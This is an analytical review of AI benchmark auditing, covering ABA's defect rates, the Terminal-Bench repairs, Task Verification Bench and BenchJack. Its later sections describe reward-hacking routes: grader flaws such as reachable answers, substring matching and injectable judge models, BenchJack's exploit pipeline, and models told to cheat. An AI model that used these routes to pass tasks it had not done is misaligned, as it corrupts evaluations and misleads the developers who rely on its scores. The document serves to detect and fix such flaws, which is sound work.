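| Field | Evaluations | Tasks audited | Major issue | Minor issues only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
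| Information retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

The kind of defect depends largely on how an evaluation grades answers. Mathematics tasks usually have one numerical answer and a simple grader, so less can go wrong in the grading, and 65% of the issues are in the instructions. Science is similar, at 69%. Safety and retrieval tasks often have long answers, which are graded using judge models or scoring guides. Grading faults make up 51% of the issues in safety and 57% in retrieval. Environment faults are almost absent from plain question sets and more common where agents need working software.

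The rate of major issues varies widely within each field. In four of the 22 safety evaluations (BenchmarkCards, BenchRisk, PrefCleanBench and SeCodePLT), ABA reported a major issue in 514 of 543 tasks. Without those four, the rate for safety would drop from 42% to about 34%. In medicine, four of the 17 evaluations account for more than half of the tasks with major issues.

When the auditor flags a major issue in nearly every task of an evaluation, the most likely explanation is a single fault in a shared part, such as the grader, reported once per task. The auditor may also have misunderstood the evaluation's design and repeated that mistake hundreds of times. A person should be able to tell which explanation is right by checking a few tasks, and the result could change the rate of major issues for a whole field.

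Many of the best-known evaluations did better than the average. ABA found major issues in none of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 5 of 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, and 21 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But it found major issues in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 80 of 220 tasks in GDPval, which tests professional work.

### The Terminal-Bench repairs

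Wang and colleagues validated ABA mainly against defects that other people had already decided to fix. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed repairs to 22 tasks in one pull request. Wang's team excluded four tasks whose changes only added computing resources or repaired the reference solution, and split the repairs to the other 18 into 21 issues.

For this test, ABA ran on the older Claude Opus 4.6 and also read trial records. It strictly matched 14 of the 21 issues (67% recall) and partly matched three more, which raises recall to 81% if partial matches count. With only 21 issues, the 95% confidence interval for strict recall runs from about 45% to 83%.

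Excluding the four tasks improves the result. In one, the container had too little memory to install its software reliably, which could make a good agent fail. If all four count as missed issues, strict recall is 14 of 25, or 56%.

ABA completely missed four of the 21 issues. One concerns fix-git, a task in which an agent must recover lost changes to a website from the project's history. The container held files left over from installation, which an agent could use to cheat. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simpler audit that found a fault of this kind. Its author gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's files and had it rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tests covered the task. Fix-git got the lowest rating of all. The author then checked the 15 tasks with low ratings and found real problems in 13.

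The difference in prompts may matter, though one example doesn't prove that the simpler audit is better. Most of ABA's instructions are about whether a competent developer could pass. The prompt covers overly generous tests only briefly, and cheating isn't its focus. Asking directly how much the tests cover may be a better way to find integrity problems.

#### How independent were the repairs?

The maintainers' fixes also involved AI auditing, though Wang and colleagues describe them as entirely independent of ABA's findings. Buchanan and colleagues, who led the repairs, used their own agents to look for defects. Their audit was the first to identify 14 of the 28 tasks repaired in the final release, Terminal-Bench 2.1, as needing repair.

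AI auditors tend to agree with each other. When Buchanan and colleagues compared Claude Code on Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5.4, the two agents' judgments of each task's main type of defect, if any, agreed with a kappa of 0.80. ABA also used Claude Code, so a list written partly by such agents should be easier for it to match than one written only by people. Any defect that all of them overlook is also missing from the list.

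People outside the project also contributed. In a release note, Terminal-Bench (2026) credits the company Z.AI with contributing to the fixes for 11 of the 28 tasks. It also thanks Together AI, where four of ABA's seven authors work. The thanks may only reflect Together AI's general support for the project, which Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge in their paper.

#### What happened to the other findings

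On the 18 repaired tasks, 58% of ABA's findings strictly matched an issue in the pull request. ABA also flagged 11 tasks that the pull request didn't cover, seven of them for major issues. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 11 findings on those seven tasks by hand and fully agreed with eight.

The final list of repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes six tasks that weren't in the original pull request. ABA had flagged only one of them, for a minor issue. The maintainers repaired none of the seven tasks outside the pull request where ABA had reported a major issue.

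ABA may still be right about the seven. For example, it found that one task requires images to be prepared in a particular way but doesn't explain how, which is a typical real defect. The maintainers may not have seen these findings, or may have considered the tasks fair. This will remain unclear until someone other than ABA's developers reviews the findings.

ABA's lack of findings on the other five newly repaired tasks is easier to interpret. Most of them needed more resources or a working reference solution, which ABA's developers don't count as defects in the task. But ABA should have found the defect in a task called overfull-hbox, where a broken environment left the grader without the correct answers, so it accepted wrong ones.

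### Two criticised tasks, BenchGuard's lists and a manual review

The second piece of evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had stopped using. ABA reported major issues in both tasks that OpenAI used to illustrate the faulty tests: the pylint task with the unguessable function name and the SymPy task whose tests cover two unmentioned problems. ABA's auditor didn't search the web or look up the original fixes. This is encouraging, but OpenAI presumably chose the two tasks because their faults are easy to explain, so the faults may also be easy to find.

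The third test used BenchGuard's two lists of known defects, one built from BenchGuard's own confirmed findings and the other from experts' revisions. Both auditors ran on Opus 4.6, and Wang and colleagues scored ABA with BenchGuard's own matching program:

| List of defects | ABA, strict | BenchGuard, strict | Each, strict or partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceAgentBench | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
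| BIXBench | 15 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The difference of two issues between ABA and BenchGuard could easily be chance. ABA's tools and extra steps may give it little advantage over BenchGuard's single call when all the parts of a task fit into one prompt. They should help more with a large software project, where an auditor has to look for the relevant files.

For the last test, reviewers checked a sample of ABA's findings by hand:

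| Findings | Number | Fully confirmed | Fully or partly confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major, static audit of 12 evaluations | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static audit of 12 evaluations | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory audit of SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

One confirmed finding concerns a question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with pictures. The question shows a painting and offers four places it could have been made for. The answer key says "royal palace", but the painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, which was made for a convent in Florence. The correct answer, "religious institution", is therefore marked wrong.

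The reviewers also rejected a finding about a Toolathlon task. The agent must give a source for each of 20 AI models, preferring official websites, then official code pages. ABA reported that for one model, the grader accepts only a private individual's copy of the code. The paper gives no reason for the rejection, and the finding looks sound judging from the published evidence, so the reviewers' verdicts are not a perfect standard either.

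This is the weakest of the four tests because the team checked its own auditor and the reviewers started from ABA's argument. However, it is the only one that estimates how many of the large static audit's findings are real.

### What 25.7% could mean

Suppose 73% of the flagged tasks really have a major issue. The share of faulty tasks then falls from 25.7% to about 19%:

```
0.257 × 0.73 = 0.188
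```

If partly confirmed findings also count, the result is about 23%.

This correction assumes that ABA's 73% precision holds across all the benchmarks, which is not a safe assumption. All 56 findings used to estimate it came from 12 well-known evaluations, none of them medical or safety evaluations. Those two fields have the highest flag rates and contain 3,310 of the 8,819 flagged tasks. If ABA's precision there were only 40%, because it wrongly flagged some unusual designs, the overall share would be under 16%. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 73% runs from about 60% to 83%.

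Another problem has the opposite effect, because the 73% refers to findings and the 25.7% refers to tasks. ABA reported an average of 1.6 major issues per flagged task, so a flagged task is more likely to be faulty than a single finding is to be correct. If a task has two findings, for example, each with an independent 73% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 93%.

None of this accounts for the defects that ABA missed. To include them, one divides by recall:

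```
true share = flagged share × precision / recall
```

The estimate goes back up to 28% if recall is 67%, as in the Terminal-Bench test, and reaches almost 38% if recall is 50%. Neither estimate is reliable, because the Terminal-Bench figure comes from a trajectory audit of one evaluation, and recall in a static audit is probably lower.

Three evaluations give an idea of how much the static audit misses, because other reviewers have examined them too:

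| Evaluation | Tasks | ABA: major | ABA: minor only | Faulty according to other reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 | 36 | at least 82 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 | 142 | 249 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 | 19 | 28 |

On SWE-bench Verified, even if all 21 tasks that ABA flagged with a major issue were among the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged defective, ABA would have identified only 26% of the 82 as major. If all the tasks it flagged with minor issues were also among the 82, it would have found 70%. Both figures are upper limits, since some of the tasks ABA flagged are surely not among the 82.

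The totals are closer for SWE-Bench Pro, where ABA flagged 227 tasks and OpenAI's engineers considered 249 broken. But ABA rated the faults in most of its 227 as minor. The engineers may have had a lower threshold for calling a task broken, or ABA may have flagged many of the broken tasks but underestimated how serious their faults were.

Buchanan and colleagues looked for missed defects more directly. They ran their own auditor on 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many evaluations, and people reviewed all 34. The auditor flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12 of them. The reviewers also found defects that the auditor had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers. ABA's developers could likewise have people review a few hundred of the tasks that ABA passed.

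### What an auditor learns from trials

Wang and colleagues ran static and trajectory audits on eight evaluations. On average, the share of tasks in the major category was 8.5 percentage points higher in the trajectory audits than in the static audits, and the share in the minor category was 2.4 points lower.

The two audits often disagreed about which tasks had major issues. Of the major issues in the trajectory audit, the static audit also rated an average of 53% as major, with a range of 29% to 63% excluding one very small evaluation. The team considers this a substantial overlap that supports the static audit. Still, someone who ran only the static audit would have missed or underrated nearly half of the major issues found in the trajectory audit.

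Some defects are visible only in trials, such as a website that has changed, a program that fails without an error message, or an agent that comes across information it shouldn't have. One Terminal-Bench task required a video from a live YouTube link. Reading the files is enough to see that the link is a risk, but someone has to try it to find out whether it still works. The maintainers later put a copy of the video in the container.

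According to Wang and colleagues, the static audit was better than the trajectory audit at finding tests that an agent could access and unclear descriptions of the data. This is odd, because the trajectory auditor can read the same files. The records may distract it, as they seemed to distract one model in the BenchGuard tests. Its instructions also start from why agents passed or failed, which could draw attention away from faults that didn't affect those trials.

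Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. The same auditor can give different answers when run twice, and the comparison doesn't include a second static audit. If two static audits agreed on only 60% of major issues, most of the apparent effect of the trial records would be noise, whereas 95% agreement would mean the records made a real difference.

Even with records of trials, auditors can miss changes in outside software and websites. Buchanan and colleagues found that three cheaper models agreed poorly on which tasks these changes affected, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.41. The researchers relied on rerunning the reference solution instead. Neither of ABA's prompts includes an instruction to do this.

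### Scores without the flagged tasks

Removing every task that the trajectory audit flagged for a major or minor issue raised the average score by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On DABstep, a data analysis benchmark, the average gain was about 12.8 percentage points. Removing only the tasks with major issues raised scores less, by about five points for the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified.

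These increases don't show that the removed tasks were faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, the top system's score rose from 79.2% (396 of 500 tasks) to 90.8%. The published percentages fit a filter that removed 108 tasks. In that case, the system had solved only 40 of the removed tasks (37%) but 356 of the other 392 (91%). Removing 108 tasks at random would have left its score at about 79%, but removing 108 sound, hard tasks could have raised it just as much as the filter did.

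Some systems also moved up or down the rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three stayed in place, but one system rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. Small differences in score can produce moves this large, since 7th and 15th place in the new ranking are only about two tasks apart (88.0% and 87.5%).

The changes on Terminal-Bench 2 were larger. Among the new top 15, gains ranged from 5.7 to 14.8 points. An agent called Terminus-KIRA, running on Claude Opus 4.6, rose from 11th to 4th, and ForgeCode, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 5th to 12th. Systems that gained little must have passed more of the flagged tasks than their rivals did. This may be because they are better at guessing unstated requirements, are more capable in general, or benefited from tests that were too generous, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

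Repairing the tasks and running the systems again gives much better evidence. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 agent-model combinations on Terminal-Bench. Scores changed by up to 12 points and positions by up to three places. The rankings before and after the repairs were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The two weakest systems scored lower after the repairs.

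The repairs also show what was wrong with individual tasks. In polyglot-c-py, the tests failed any agent that left an extra file in a folder, although the instruction didn't forbid this. After the maintainers changed the tests, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. The pass rate on overfull-hbox fell from 53% to 37% because the repaired grader no longer accepted wrong answers. If the maintainers had removed these tasks instead, nobody would have learned that most systems could do the first one and that the old scores on the second were too high.

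A developer could also abuse task removal by excluding only the flagged tasks that its own model fails and reporting the higher score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They published every finding with its evidence so that others can dispute it, and chose not to release an official "cleaned" ranking.

### Does the auditor blame the task when agents fail?

The trajectory auditor can see which trials failed. If it tends to treat failure as a sign of a bad task, it will flag hard tasks, and removing them will raise scores only by making the benchmark easier. To guard against this, its instructions classify a failure as the tested agent's fault if the agent misread a clear instruction, made a programming mistake or ran out of time because of a poor strategy.

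Wang and colleagues tested this objection by sorting the tasks into four groups based on whether the agent had passed and whether ABA had reported a major issue. They reasoned that if the trajectory audit merely tracked failure, its extra flags would be on tasks that agents had failed. But on most of the evaluations, it flagged at least as many passed tasks as the static audit did.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a flag is just another name for a failure. It doesn't rule out a weaker bias. Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which an agent passes 70 and fails 30:

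| Tasks | Flagged in static audit | Flagged in trajectory audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 passed | 10 (14%) | 12 (17%) |
| 30 failed | 10 (33%) | 20 (67%) |

The trajectory audit flags more of the passed tasks than the static audit does, so it meets the team's standard. But 10 of its 12 additional flags are on failed tasks, which doubles the chance that a failed task is flagged.

Even that pattern wouldn't prove bias. Faulty tasks make agents fail, so a perfect auditor would also flag more failed tasks than passed ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could hide the results from the auditor and remove the grader's output from the records. They could also give the auditor records from a weak agent and a strong agent on the same tasks. A biased auditor would flag more tasks after reading the weak agent's records.

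The manual review is more reassuring than the test with four groups. If the auditor often mistook hard tasks for faulty ones, reviewers should have rejected many of its findings, but they fully confirmed 23 of 25. However, all 25 came from SWE-bench Verified, where the earlier human audit suggests that a large share of the tasks that strong models fail are defective. An auditor that blamed the task for every failure would do fairly well there and much worse on an evaluation with hard but fair tasks.

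### Sixty cents a task

A static audit with ABA costs about $0.60 per task. Wang and colleagues estimated this from ten audits in each of six evaluations, at the published prices for Opus 4.7. The average for each evaluation ranged from $0.40 for MMMU-Pro to $0.80 for OSWorld-Verified. The auditor rereads much of the same text at each step, and the audits would cost considerably more if Anthropic did not charge only a tenth of the normal price for text stored from an earlier step.

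Auditing a 500-task evaluation therefore costs $200 to $400. BenchGuard with Opus 4.6 cost about 12 cents per question on BIXBench, so the ability to explore files raises the price roughly fivefold. The estimate doesn't cover the trajectory audit, which also requires running the trials or having saved records of them.

Auditing all 34,285 tasks at $0.60 each would cost about $21,000. ABA reported 14,024 major issues in them. If a person spent two minutes checking each one, that would take 467 hours and cost about $23,000 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. This estimate excludes checking the minor issues and repairing the tasks.

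## Task Verification Bench: scoring auditors on defects that maintainers later admitted

The main test of ABA compared its findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had decided to make. Park (2026), in the ICML workshop paper *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, used the same idea to build a benchmark for auditors called Task Verification Bench. An agent running GPT-5.4 correctly identified 35% to 60% of the defects that maintainers later admitted, depending on the set of tasks. Park also found that looser scoring can overstate an auditor's performance by up to 54 percentage points.

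### Using corrected versions as an answer key

Developers of coding benchmarks often release corrected versions. Comparing the old and new versions shows which tasks the developers now accept were faulty and what they changed. Park gives the auditor only the original files and checks whether it reports the defect the developers later admitted.

In a typical admission, the release note for Terminal-Bench 2.1 states that the instruction for query-optimize, a task about database queries, specified PostgreSQL, but the tests expected output from Spark SQL, a different system. An auditor that sees only the original task should report this mismatch.

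The auditor under test doesn't help write this kind of answer key, whereas BenchGuard helped write its key of 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench. Developers also have little reason to invent faults in their own work. Other agents may have helped with the key, though, as they did with the Terminal-Bench 2 repairs.

Some of these defects are hard to spot. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 28 of them still needed repairs.

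### Flagging a task and explaining what is wrong

Suppose the developers have admitted defects in 100 tasks, one in each, and an auditor gets these results:

| Auditor's report | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty, with the right cause | 36 |
| Faulty, with a different cause | 54 |
| No fault | 10 |

Verdict-level recall, which counts every flag on a faulty task, is 90%, while root-cause recall, which counts only strict matches, is 36%. The two percentages are invented, but the 54-point gap between them is the largest that Park measured.

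Park requires auditors to identify the right cause because somebody has to act on the diagnosis. An auditor could flag the bicycle task for not specifying the number of decimal places. The auditor would be right that the task is defective, but with a rule about decimals added, the task would still reject the reasonable answer of 4.

Verdict-level recall is also easy to inflate, because an auditor that calls every task faulty scores 100%. Even a good auditor gets some verdicts right by chance. When Buchanan and colleagues compared their auditing workflow with the final Terminal-Bench repairs, its recall was 71.4% and its precision 57.1%. Those percentages are consistent with the workflow flagging 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. Choosing 35 of the 89 tasks at random would have caught about 11 of the repaired ones. The workflow had also helped to select the repairs,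 so Buchanan and colleagues treat the figures as agreement with the release, not independent discovery.

Root-cause matching can be unfair to an auditor if a task has more than one defect. According to the release note, the trouble with query-optimize came from the mismatch between database systems. In their paper, Buchanan and colleagues instead describe a test that required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement the instruction didn't mention. Both explanations may be true, but an auditor that reported only one would be marked wrong if the answer key listed only the other. So some of the 54 "different causes" in the invented example could be real defects.

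### About half the defects

GPT-5.4, running through Codex in a "verify-only" setup, had a recall of 35% to 60% across tasks from SWE-bench and two separate parts of Terminal-Bench. This is close to its result in the BenchGuard test, where it exactly matched 12 of 24 issues that experts had identified. The two tests used very different tasks, so "about half" seems a reasonable summary of this model's recall.

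Park considers this useful for deciding which tasks people should examine first, but far from fully automated auditing. The time saved would also depend on the number of false alarms, and Park doesn't report a false-alarm rate in the abstract.

### When the auditor blames its own code

Park gave GPT-5.4 access to the harness, the software that runs a task's tests, so it could run the tests as well as read them. The agent tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code, which Park calls "self-attribution anchoring". Gemini tended to avoid this error, and Park concludes that the choice of model matters more than the design of the auditing process.

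The bicycle task shows how this could happen. The agent follows the instruction and writes 4, and the grader rejects that answer. The agent assumes it made a mistake and tries other ways of cleaning the data until it drops the trips under a minute. Its new answer, 7, passes. The agent has discovered the hidden filter, but it may take the pass as proof that the task works.

This habit is sensible in ordinary programming, because a failed test usually means the code is wrong. Training may strengthen it. As *Verifying the Verifiers* describes, when developers train a model by rewarding success on coding tasks, every failure counts against the model, even if the task is at fault. A model trained this way could learn to keep changing its code and never question the test. This explanation is plausible, but Park's result doesn't establish it.

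Models can also rate their own work too highly. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), GPT-5 rated incorrect code it had written higher than Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same code. A failed test may outweigh this bias.

One remedy is to have a separate model judge whether the AI system or the task caused each failure. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had four combinations of agent and model attempt every task in SWE-Bench Pro, then had a judge model read each failed attempt and attribute the failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that were not flagged by an earlier audit that only read the files. People do seem able to agree on which is at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators classified 158 cases with a kappa above 0.84.

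Another remedy is to have the agent write a valid solution that it expects the tests to reject. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. When Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol suspected that a test was too strict, an agent wrote a "witness", a fix that followed the instruction but differed from the reference solution in the suspicious detail. The auditors could report a defect only if the tests rejected the witness.

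A failure here confirms the agent's suspicion, so the agent has little reason to blame its own code. The audit found tests that rejected valid fixes in 1,091 tasks (48%), and both models supported the verdict in 963 of them. Running the tests proves only that they reject the witness, so a model still has to judge whether the witness is a reasonable fix.

### Why infrastructure defects are harder to find

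Park concludes that agents can save people considerable work on defects in a task's text (including the instruction, tests and reference solution), but that checking the infrastructure still requires human expertise. The infrastructure is everything that runs the task, such as containers, software packages, memory limits and the programs that collect test results.

The evidence of a text defect is usually in the files. The auditor can compare the request for PostgreSQL with the test for Spark SQL and see that they conflict. An infrastructure defect may appear only at run time, or it may be in code that many tasks share.

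*VerifierBench* (2026) describes a defect in the program that reads Terminal-Bench's test results. The program counts skipped tests as passed, so a test that never ran can help an AI system pass. The researchers found false passes in 35 tasks by re-examining recorded test output. An auditor that opened only the files for each task would have missed the defect because it is outside those files.

Rerunning the reference solution catches tasks that have broken because outside software or websites changed. But it wouldn't reveal the skipped tests, because the reference solution passes whether or not they run. To find them, someone has to inspect the test output or submit a wrong solution.

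When Buchanan and colleagues tried their workflow on Harbor-Index, it missed two bugs in shared grading code. One made the grader run each submitted program twice, and the other made it mishandle special characters. Together the bugs affected 13 tasks. The workflow also missed a grader that gave inconsistent results, a defect that an auditor might notice only by running the grader several times.

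Some text defects are hard to find too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems paired with translations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The models found explicit mismatches, such as a wrong definition, far more reliably than translations that subtly changed a problem's meaning. They also raised many false alarms.

### Which defects developers admit

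A defect can enter Task Verification Bench only if somebody noticed it and the developers agreed to fix it. The benchmark therefore probably over-represents graders that reject correct work, because people are more likely to complain about losing points than about getting points they didn't earn. An auditor could score well on the benchmark and still be poor at finding graders that accept incorrect work.

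The answer key also depends heavily on who does the correcting. Several teams have reviewed the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. One revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from publicly reported problems:

| Review | Tasks judged faulty or changed |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 |
| OpenAI's agents and supervising researcher | 200 |
| OpenAI's engineers | 249 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 480 |

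An auditor that flagged exactly the 102 tasks on the shortest list would have 100% verdict-level recall against that list but at most 21% against the longest. The lists differ partly because the teams looked for different things. For example, the longest list includes tasks whose instructions gave away part of the solution.

Agents and maintainers may also notice different kinds of defects in benchmarks, as they seem to in ordinary software. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched ordinary software for bugs, and the best found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. The models more often found local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of input.

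The test can also become less reliable over time, because published corrections and the discussion around them can end up in the training data of later models. A model could then recall a defect instead of finding it in the code. Buchanan and colleagues turned off web search when they tested their auditors, but that doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A safer test would use only defects that developers admitted after the model's training ended, though there may be very few.

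### Results with newer models

GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and nobody appears to have published Task Verification Bench results for newer models. The closest evidence comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for tests that enforce details the instruction leaves open. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the instruction is to stop a date field from crashing when a user enters a huge year, but the test requires the program to return exactly "0-0-0", which the instruction never mentions.

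Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read only the instruction and the tests. A task counted as faulty if both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable fix. Together they flagged 100 of the 112 tasks in which earlier human reviews had found this defect (89%), and 4 of the 94 that appeared sound (4%). Opus 5.5 alone had the same totals. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 94% of the faulty tasks, but also 18% of the apparently sound ones.

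The 89% figure isn't comparable with Park's 35% to 60% because it was measured under easier conditions. It is verdict-level recall, so a model gets credit even if it objects to the wrong line of a test. The models also had to look for only one type of defect, and the researchers deliberately chose clear cases.

Memory could also have helped the models. They flagged 97% of the faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench, for which OpenAI had released its reviewers' ratings in 2024. They flagged only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, which another team repaired in 2026. The data also fit Aggarwal and Hu's explanation, which is that SWE-Bench Pro's longer instructions settle more details, so it is harder to tell what they leave open.

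The two models then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23.4%). If their error rates on the clear cases held for the whole set, the share of faulty tasks, *f*, would be about 23%, and about 87% of the flags would be right:

```
0.234 = 0.89 × f + 0.04 × (1 - f), so f = 0.23
0.89 × 0.23 / 0.234 = 0.87
```

But the rate of false flags is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval extends to 10%, and at that rate only about 65% of the flags would be right. Borderline tasks could lower that share further.

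Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests that the models had flagged, then used the new tests to regrade 2,186 fixes that leading AI systems had written and the original tests had failed. The loosened tests passed 61% of them. Loosening any test would let more fixes pass, so they also made Opus 5.5 loosen tests that neither model had flagged. Only 29% of the failed fixes passed those.

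This experiment gives weak evidence that the models had found the right cause. When Opus 5.5 loosened the flagged tests, 61% of the fixes passed if it had seen the models' explanations and 49% if it hadn't, so the explanations seem to have helped it find the right requirement. The evidence is weak because Opus 5.5 was both an auditor and the model that changed the tests, and because a fix that passes a looser test may be wrong. For example, one of the new tests would accept "/tmp/pylint" as the location of a program, though nothing in the instruction supports that.

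## BenchJack: testing whether a score can be earned without doing the task

BenchJack looks for graders that give a good score to an AI system that hasn't done the task, whereas the audits in the previous sections mostly catch graders that fail correct work. When it finds a likely weakness, it builds an exploit and runs the benchmark to see what score the exploit gets. In results published in May 2026, it scored almost perfectly on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any of their tasks.

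Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (not the Wang and colleagues who built ABA), built BenchJack. They use "reward hacking" to mean something an AI system does during an evaluation. A developer who edits the grader beforehand, or gives the answers to its own model, is cheating, not reward hacking. Zhong, Segal and colleagues point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) that no repair to the grader can prevent such cheating.

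### Why a demonstration is better evidence than a warning

An auditor can make a reported flaw hard to dispute by exploiting it. Suppose the auditor reports that the bicycle task's grader accepts any text containing a 7. The task's developers may doubt that this matters, or assume that some later step would catch a silly answer. If the auditor submits "0123456789" through the official program and gets a pass, the developers can rerun the test themselves.

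Running the exploit also removes many of the false alarms that people have to filter out of a static audit like ABA's, because an exploit based on a misreading of the code usually won't score. The run also shows how many tasks a flaw affects, which is hard to judge from a description.

A high score still needs checking, because the auditor may have done the task after all. Zhong and colleagues told three models to pass tasks by cheating, and a judge model classified a quarter of the 4,848 passing attempts as honest solutions. An exploit could also depend on something an AI system wouldn't have in a real evaluation. BenchJack's instructions therefore require it to use the benchmark's official program and a normal agent, and to leave the benchmark's code unchanged before the run. It may rely only on information and actions available to a model being tested.

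A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that the same team had reached 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use. A month later, the team's paper reported exploits for all 369 OSWorld tasks. Anyone who had taken the April figure as a limit would have wrongly considered about a quarter of the benchmark safe.

### Eight kinds of design flaw

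The team reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes:

| Flaw | What is wrong with the design |
| --- | --- |
| Poor separation | The AI system and the grader share files, a container or a running program |
| Reachable answers | The system can get the reference answers while it works |
| Execution of submissions | The grader runs text from the system as code |
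| Unprotected judge model | The judge can mistake part of an answer for its own instructions |
| Weak answer matching | The grader accepts text that merely contains the right answer |
| Gaps in scoring logic | Some route through the scoring code gives credit without checking the work |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes test results that the system could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The system has access that the task doesn't require |

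The flaws often combine. Unrestricted internet access may do little harm if nothing useful is online, but is serious if the answers are public. The team acknowledges that new kinds of evaluation may have flaws that fit none of the eight classes.

### From reading the code to getting a score

BenchJack directs a coding agent, which was Claude Code in the published tests, through three main stages.

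In the first, reconnaissance, the agent finds the scoring code and lists all the tasks. It also maps every point where the grader receives input that the AI system could have influenced.

The agent then scans for flaws, marking each of the eight classes as present, absent or uncertain. For each flaw, it records the relevant lines of code, the affected tasks and the severity.

In the last stage, exploit construction, the agent writes a program that runs the benchmark, usually with scripted replies in place of a real model's. It then checks the program against the rules above and lists only the tasks that the program passed.

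The agent can also use fixed-rule scanners, programs that search code for known patterns. One rule finds every place where a grader uses Python's `eval()` function, which runs text as code. These searches are quick even in a large project and give the agent a list of places to inspect.

Logic errors are harder because they often look like ordinary code. The bicycle grader and the repaired LeakTest grader from the Inspect Evals section both check whether one piece of text contains another:

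```
passed = "7" in open("answer.txt").read()
leaked = secret in reply
```

The first line is a mistake and the second is a sensible check, but a rule that flags one will probably flag the other. A reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing what each task is for. BenchJack's instructions warn the agent that the scanners can raise false alarms and will certainly miss some flaws, so the agent also has to read the surrounding code.

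### The 30-question checklist

The team turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist for people who want to check a benchmark by hand. It focuses on security, while Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist also covers task validity and reporting.

| Category | Questions | Example, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation | 6 | Does the grading code run outside the AI system's container? |
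| Input handling | 4 | Does the grader check the format of an answer before processing it? |
| Judge models | 5 | Do clear markers separate the answer from the judge's instructions? |
| Answer matching | 5 | Do crashed tasks still count towards the total? |
| Scoring logic | 3 | Does an agent that submits nothing score zero on every task? |
| Permissions | 5 | Can the system reach only the websites that the task needs? |
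| Adversarial testing | 2 | Has someone tried to cheat the whole process from start to finish? |

Some of these checks take very little work. For example, submitting empty answers doesn't require an AI system and would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks.

The checklist also calls for exact or nearly exact matching of short answers, which could bring back the bicycle task's problem, where the grader failed "7" because the stored answer was "7.0". Another item calls for explicit handling of number formats. A grader that converted the submitted and stored answers to numbers before comparing them would satisfy both items.

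Neither the checklist nor BenchJack is designed to find graders that reject correct work. On the bicycle task, BenchJack should find that a string of digits passes, but it could easily miss the hidden filter. The paper confuses the two problems. It says OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that over half of the sampled tasks had tests that could pass incorrect solutions, but OpenAI's engineers had mostly found tests that fail correct solutions.

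### Near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks

The table gives the number of tasks that BenchJack passed without doing them, first on the original benchmark and then after one round of repairs:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | After one repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentBench | Mixed agent tasks | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 (15%) |
| FrontierSWE | Very long programming tasks | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 (100%) |
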